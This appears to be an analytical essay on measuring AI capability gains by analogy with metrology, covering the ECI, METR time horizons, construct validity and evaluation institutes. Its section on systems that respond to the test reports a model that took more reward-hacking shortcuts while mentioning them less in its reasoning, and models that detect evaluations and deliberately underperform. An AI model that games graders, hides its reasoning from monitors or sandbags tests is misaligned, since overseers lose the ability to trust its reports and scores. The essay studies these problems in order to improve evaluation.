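Most AI systems do not compete head to head, but a test question can take the place of an opponent. In the simplest version of item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers, the chance that a person of ability C answers a question of difficulty D correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(C − D)))

This is Elo's formula in different units, with one unit of ability equal to about 174 rating points. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook *AI Measurement Science* teaches both methods in the same chapter.

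The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method to AI. It treats each benchmark as one long question, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes fitting a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A steep benchmark goes from low scores to high ones over a narrow range of capability. The approach comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It can compare models that never took the same test, which is useful because an old test is too easy for new models and a new one too hard for old models.

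Suppose three models took two tests, both with a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not taken |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not taken | 88% |

A score of 27% puts a model 1 unit below the test's difficulty, and 88% puts it 2 units above. So the middle model is 3 units better than the old one, and the new model is 3 units better than the middle one. The new model is therefore 6 units better than the old one, even though they never took the same test.

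The middle model links the two tests as silver linked Wedgwood's two temperature scales, but one such model is not enough. If the hard test's slope were 2, the same scores would put the new model only 1.5 units above the middle one, and the table doesn't rule that out. To work out the hard test's slope from the easier test's, evaluators need at least two models of different ability that took both tests.

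If no model took both tests, the gap between the two groups could be any size. Adding 10 units to the hard test's difficulty, and to the capability of every model that took it, leaves every predicted score the same. The software may still print a number, because the ECI uses Bayesian statistics, which start from assumptions about likely values, and those assumptions would determine the gap.

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its figures can't be directly compared with the public index because too few results connect the internal tests to the public ones. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the public index, and notes that most of the models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

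The join also fails if the tests measure different abilities. Suppose the hard test consists of diagrams, and the middle model was trained mostly on text. It scores 12% where a model equally good at diagrams and text would have scored 50%. The diagram test then looks 2 units harder than it should, and every later model that does well on it is rated 2 units too high. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to put people on the scale as well. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single difficulty rating fits both. The four-axis index gives each test-taker four ability scores instead of one, which fits uneven systems better but no longer produces a single number for a gain.

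Lewis also questions whether a unit on the ECI represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Under the logistic curve, a rise in benchmark score from 27% to 50% counts as 1 unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as 2. Other curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Benchmarks released since 2024 also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average. Lewis suggests that the steeper slopes may explain some of the apparent acceleration in AI progress in 2024, since many of the new benchmarks tested reasoning, which new models had just become good at. He calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

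Claims about speed depend heavily on the scale having equal steps. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. METR then examined the company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's main estimate as about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, and reports that Anthropic's recent progress on the ECI was also about twice as fast.

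If a unit at the top of the ECI took half as much real improvement as a unit lower down, steady progress would look like a doubling in pace. Nobody has shown that this happened, and METR also had other evidence. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate against anything except the public scale. Unequal units would cast doubt on the factor of two, but the newer models could still be better than the older ones.

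### Measuring difficulty in hours of human work

METR's time horizon gives capability in a unit that anyone can picture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each system, METR fits a curve to the chance p of success on a task that takes people a time t:

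log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂h − log₂t)

When t equals h, the right side is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 2 hours and β at 0.6, the system would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster than people do. A system with a 2-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of around that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

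Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the second figure. The horizon was doubling every four months, so this interval covers more than a year of progress. Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, so the estimate depended on the few long ones. If a system solves five of ten such tasks, it could easily have solved three or seven by chance. In May, METR estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

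In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. The new suite includes tasks that depend on judgement and much longer tasks whose lengths are partly estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

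The trend is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both while allowing for errors in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, every horizon rises by that factor and the doubling time stays the same.

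An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. Suppose METR gave its longest tasks to its best engineers, who finished an 8-hour task in 4 hours. Progress from 1-hour to 8-hour tasks is three doublings, but it would then be measured as two. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to estimate how difficult METR's 228 earlier tasks were for AI systems, and compared these estimates with how long the tasks took people. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. For longer tasks, the relation between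 difficulty and human time was nearly a straight line, but the longest tasks took about 30 hours, and there may be another flat or steep stretch beyond that.

Some commentators have used the ECI to estimate horizons that METR has not measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Much of the gap may come from differences between the tasks, since METR's are tidy and a computer can score them, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier ones. Whatever the cause, someone who used the estimates to decide how long a job to give an AI at work would be badly misled.

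### Tasks that no person has finished

METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, so METR has to keep building longer ones. In January, METR had expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks, as described in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. At the same hourly rate, the same number of tasks lasting three months, or about 500 hours each, would cost around $16 million.

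Estimating how long a task takes people costs less than timing them, and METR already used estimates for some tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, and that METR used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra adds that estimates were more common among the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the best systems.

People also give up on long tasks or get them wrong. METR's formula leaves out their failed attempts, and when ErnestScribbler included them, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing an AI system's success rate with people's on tasks of the same length. If people finished only 30% of 16-hour tasks, a system that finished 40% would do better than they did, even though its 50% horizon would be under 16 hours. METR has given these human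 success rates little weight because the people it hired had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

If nobody succeeds at a task, there are no completion times to average, so the task has no length in METR's sense. Failed attempts give only a lower limit. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so a proof evidently takes longer than any of them spent on it, but no one can convert those years into hours for one skilled person. An expert could guess how long a person would need, but there would be no measured time to check the guess against.

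The length of a task also depends on who does it. Lewis notes that METR's engineers were about ten times faster than hired contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. He asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. Ten years, a thousand years and never are all defensible answers, and the time horizon of a system that made the discovery would depend on which one was used.

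Evaluators could keep the tasks but stop measuring their difficulty in hours of human work. As long as a computer can score the answers, they can use item response theory to estimate a task's difficulty from which AI systems solve it. Nguyen and Fithian calculated AI systems' abilities on such a scale, and after rescaling, the results almost matched METR's estimates on a logarithmic chart. Such a scale could extend past the longest task any person has finished, as long as some systems solve tasks that others fail. Its unit would be a change in the odds of solving those particular tasks, which nobody could convert into days of human work.

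## Where does the comparison with metrology fail?

Metrologists can rely on several things that AI evaluators can't. When they compare standards of mass, they know that they are all measuring the same quantity. The mass of a metal cylinder doesn't depend on what anyone hopes it will be, and the constants of nature stay the same from one decade to the next. Governments also pay for institutes to make the comparisons and publish the results. Some of these differences between the two fields matter less than they first seem to.

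### Whether capability is a quantity

If A is heavier than B and B is heavier than C, then A is heavier than C. Two 1 kg weights balance one 2 kg weight. Numbers can represent masses because masses behave like this. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* proposes asking whether numbers can represent AI capability too, starting with the relation "is at least as capable as". That relation has to put systems in a consistent order before anyone can give them a number for capability.

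It may not. Suppose three systems take three tests.

| Test | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | A | B | C |
| Law | B | C | A |
| Medicine | C | A | B |

Suppose systems A, B and C take three tests. A beats B on two of them, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. If "more capable" means winning more tests, then A is more capable than B, B is more capable than C, and C is more capable than A. No single score for each system can represent that. An average across the tests would rank them, but the ranking would depend on how much weight each test got.

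The proposed theory would combine this kind of analysis with metrology and with psychometrics, in which psychologists infer traits such as intelligence from people's answers. So far it is an outline and has no scale for measuring a gain.

Psychologists also use the term construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write in *Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities for AI safety, that existing AI tests often have weak construct validity. *Reality Check* gives the example of developers who test models on college admission tests and professional exams written for people. Someone who passes a law exam can usually remember what a client told them last week, so examiners don't test for it. A model could pass the exam without being able to remember this. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized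 AI Evaluation* that even in people, there is no widely accepted way to define an ability such as reasoning.

Even when a quantity is well understood, two models can perform about equally well on standard tests and still measure it differently. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two simple models to estimate air temperature from humidity readings and chemical sensors. Each model used some sensors that the other did not. On data from a later period, their average errors were similar, their stated margins of error were about equally reliable, and added noise harmed them about equally. By the usual standards of machine learning, either could replace the other, but the gap between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature.

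Suppose one model reads 11° when the temperature is 10°, and 29° when it is 30°, while another reads 9° and 31°. Both are off by 1° each time, but the first measures a rise of 18° and the second 22°. Two AI benchmarks could likewise disagree about the size of a capability gain even if they predicted equally well how systems perform in use. In Žliobaitė's view, such a disagreement means that the procedure does not fully specify what it measures, and that nobody is justified in calling one model right and the other wrong.

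Žliobaitė deliberately chose different sensors for the two models and used a single data set, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. Early mercury thermometers disagreed too, yet temperature still turned out to be a quantity. Evaluators could apply Regnault's test for thermometers to AI by having separate teams build tests of the same ability. If the tests put ten systems in the same order with the same relative gaps, that ability is behaving like a quantity. If they don't, evaluators should probably split it into narrower abilities and try again.

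Verifying a gain doesn't require a single number for capability. A new version that is better at programming, law and medicine is better overall, whatever weight each field gets. The weights affect only the size of its gain. If a system improves by 10 points in programming and 2 in law, the overall gain is 6 points with equal weights and 9.2 if programming counts for 90%.

### Systems that respond to the test

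Frequent use can wear down a kilogram standard, so the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps some of its working standards in reserve. Unlike that wear, AI test scores can depend on what result someone wants, because developers decide what a system learns from and often train it to score well.

The simplest problem is contamination, where test questions end up in the training data. According to Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the training set. Suppose a system can answer 70% of a test's 1,000 questions, and its next version is no better but has seen 200 of them with their answers. The new version will get all 200 right and 70% of the rest, for a score of 76%, so the developer would measure a 6-point gain even though the system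 had not improved.

Evaluators can copy BIPM's remedy and hold back some of the questions. If a system scores 90% on 500 public questions and 80% on 500 equally difficult unpublished ones, the standard uncertainty of the gap is about 2.2 points. The 10-point gap is therefore very unlikely to be chance, and most of it probably comes from familiarity with the public questions. The unpublished questions also become less reliable with use, because each use gives developers another chance to see them or adjust to them, so evaluators have to use them sparingly.

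Training can also ruin a measure without any leaked questions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning a high grade without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that only works on the grader's examples. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

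If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it would mention 89 and take 11 silently. If the total then rose by 26%, as the signs did, the model would take 126 at the end, mentioning 80 and taking 46 silently. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth. Anyone who judged the model by counting words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

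This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart observed the effect in monetary policy in 1975. At the start of Google's run, the model's written reasoning was a good sign of shortcuts because the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of them. But the model could reduce the penalty on its reasoning either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and training produced more of the second.

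Google's evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the words stayed about equally common throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused their decline. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that in earlier experiments by other researchers, this kind of training sometimes made reasoning misleading and sometimes left it readable.

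Google's researchers could see what had happened because they had a second measure, the signs of shortcuts in the solutions, which did not match the words. The true answers served as the second measure in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to keep at least one measure out of training, but a developer's promise to do so is hard for an outsider to check.

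A model can also behave differently because it has detected a test. Gasser and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. They report direct evidence that leading AI models can tell when they are being evaluated, and they warn that a model could learn to adapt to test conditions without anyone programming it to. It might do better than it does in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse, for example if a high score on a dangerous ability would lead the developer to restrict it. Google's assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks includes a section on "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

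Underperformance can create a false gain or hide a real one. Suppose an old version of a system could answer 80% of the questions but deliberately fails a fifth of those, so it scores 64%. If the new version is no better but doesn't hold back, it scores 80%, and the developer sees a gain of 16 points. Unpublished questions don't solve this, because a model could also recognise them as a test.

If inspectors had measured the car's emissions on an ordinary road, Volkswagen's software would have had no test conditions to recognise. AI evaluators can do something similar by grading a sample of the work a system does for real users and comparing those grades with its test results. Few do this well yet. A March 2026 NIST report, cited by Gasser and colleagues, found that the monitoring of AI systems after release is underdeveloped and lacks even shared terms.

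Success is still good evidence of an ability if the answer can be checked, because a model can't fake a valid proof of a theorem. Failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because the model can hide it. Song and colleagues conclude that current tests can't rule out a harmful capability, and they call for methods that use few resources to detect abilities a model has suppressed.

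### Looking for a defining constant

The Planck constant has the same value in every laboratory, nobody owns it, and well-tested physics connects it to any mass from a speck of dust to a lorry. By contrast, the tasks people want AI to do keep changing, and so do the tests. El Filali and Bedar point out that image-recognition tests such as ImageNet drove progress for years, but newer benchmarks can go from almost impossible to nearly solved in months. They cite the advice that a new test is already obsolete if the best model scores 80% on release day.

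Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, because people stop buying some goods and start buying others. They can price both the old and the new basket of goods in the year they switch. Evaluators can likewise test both versions of a system on the old and the new tasks. If the score rises from 60% to 75% on the old tasks and from 20% to 50% on the new ones, the new version has clearly improved, but by 15 points on the first set and 30 points on the second.

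The most obvious candidate for a constant in AI evaluation is a fixed formal problem. A theorem never changes, but a system can memorise its proof once someone publishes it. Evaluators could avoid that by fixing a rule for generating problems and drawing new ones for each test. For instance, they might rate each system by the largest random 3-SAT problems it can solve half the time in one hour on a specified computer. Any laboratory could reproduce this scale, and it would not depend on human ability. But a program that can only solve 3-SAT would probably beat every language model on it. No theory connects the size of the logic problems a system can solve to the quality of its legal opinions in the way that physics connects the Planck constant to the mass of a steel cylinder.

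Physical outcomes are closer than an answer key to what people care about, and they depend less on human judgement. But the questions are harder in some years than in others, since hurricanes are more erratic in some seasons. Forecasters can partly correct for this by comparing a system with a simple rule, such as always giving the long-run frequency of rain for that date. If the rule has a Brier score of 0.20 and the system has 0.15, the system's score is a quarter lower, which is better. The rule stays fixed, but the same reduction may take less skill in a settled year than in a stormy one. Outcomes can show which of two forecasts was closer to the truth, but they don't provide a unit of forecasting ability.

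A third possibility is an ordinary AI model that nobody changes. If a developer published the model's files, every laboratory could have an exact copy, and the copies would not collect dirt as a platinum cylinder does. Evaluators could set the model's rating at zero and rate every other system by how often it produced better work than the model. This would fix the starting point of the scale, which games between chess engines can't do. It would not guarantee equal units, and someone would still have to judge which work was better. After a few years every new system would win almost every time, so evaluators would have to freeze a newer model and link it to the old one, adding some uncertainty with each link.

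Such a model would be an artefact standard, like the old kilogram. Metrologists defined the kilogram by an artefact from 1889 to 2019, so AI evaluators don't need a constant to verify a gain. Metrologists fixed the Planck constant only after independent experiments had agreed on its value to within a few parts in 10⁸. Žliobaitė argues that agreement between different instruments, rather than the construction of any one of them, defines a quantity. Choosing a constant for an AI ability would achieve very little until evaluators can show that kind of agreement in measuring it.

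### Who would run the comparisons

In 1875, governments signed the Metre Convention, a treaty on measurement that created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). National institutes now publish how far their standards deviate from each other, even when the result is embarrassing. AI evaluation has some of the same parts, but they are not yet connected.

NIST's *Metrology Center* is an online catalogue of ways to measure AI systems. Its entries range from Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance, to ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning. Anyone can propose an entry in about half an hour, and the review is public, but NIST does not endorse or validate the entries. The catalogue should help people use terms consistently, but it can't show whether two laboratories using the same method get the same result.

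*The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a paper from Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), says that metrologists' thoroughness can make them slow, and that they have less money and fewer staff than large technology companies. It rules out competing with those companies and leaves the continuous certification of AI systems to others. NPL has worked on AI for heart recordings, mammograms, wearable sensors and pollen counts. In most of these, the system interprets readings from a physical instrument, so an uncertainty budget can start from the instrument, whereas an essay has no equivalent starting point.

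Several governments have also set up institutes to test advanced AI for safety and security. An international network of them ran its first joint test in November 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose files are public. This is easier than sending a weight around the world, because every institute can test an identical copy at the same time. Such a test would become a key comparison only if each institute also stated its uncertainty and published its deviation from the others.

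Suppose three institutes tested the same model on the same questions and reported scores of 71%, 74% and 83%, each with a standard uncertainty of 2 points. The highest and lowest differ by 12 points, over four times the uncertainty of the difference, so at least one institute's uncertainty budget omits an effect of its procedure. El Filali and Bedar describe some likely causes. Small details, such as the format of the prompt or the spacing of the text, can change a model's score considerably. Until the institutes found the cause, nobody should trust a gain of a few points between an old version tested by one institute and a new version tested by another. The comparison would still be useful if the model were years out of date by the time it finished, because a key comparison tests the laboratories' procedures. Metrologists' slowness would therefore matter less here than when a developer is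 waiting to release a product.

Song and colleagues make a practical case for this work. More than a hundred people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to discuss the priorities, and the contributors included staff from the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes. Song and colleagues argue that imprecise measurement forces developers to leave large safety margins. Suppose a dangerous ability begins at 50 on some scale, and a developer wants to stay two standard uncertainties below it. The developer has to stop at 30 if the uncertainty is 10, but can go up to 44 if it is 3. Song and colleagues also want testing systems that prevent evaluators from copying the model and developers from seeing the exact tests, which would make contamination much harder.

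There is a legal reason too. The EU's AI Act requires developers of some general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools". El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act gives little guidance on what those are.

Gasser and colleagues doubt that better tests will be enough. Evaluators usually replace a worn-out benchmark with a harder one, but developers then compete on the new one until its scores mean little too. Gasser and colleagues want independent bodies whose main job is to check the tests. They suggest that a benchmark may be failing if scores suddenly approach the maximum, the leading systems' scores bunch together, or scores rise with no matching improvement in real use. They would also give every major test an expiry date, after which it would be invalid unless someone had shown that it still worked.

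One comparison is with the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror was the wrong shape by just over two thousandths of a millimetre, although NASA's contractor had tested it before launch. The test equipment was badly calibrated, and nobody made an effective independent check. Metrologists know this kind of failure and how to remedy it, so the example supports borrowing from metrology at least as much as it warns against relying on measurement.

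Gasser and colleagues go too far in treating decay as inevitable for all metrics. A system trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts gets better at producing valid proofs, and a system trained to predict rain gets better at predicting rain. A measure decays under pressure when there is an easier way to satisfy it than doing what people want. Most answer keys and judges allow this, and the argument is convincing in those cases. Metrologists already follow some of Gasser and colleagues' advice, since they revise the consensus value of the kilogram after each comparison and have written down when they can stop using it.

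Commercial motives are harder to deal with. A national laboratory gains nothing if its kilogram comes out heavy, whereas an AI developer can gain customers and investors from a high score. Shopkeepers have a similar motive to tamper with their scales, so inspectors check the scales with weights they don't control. An AI institute could check AI models in the same way if it had tests no developer had seen, access to each new model, and enough computing time to run the tests.
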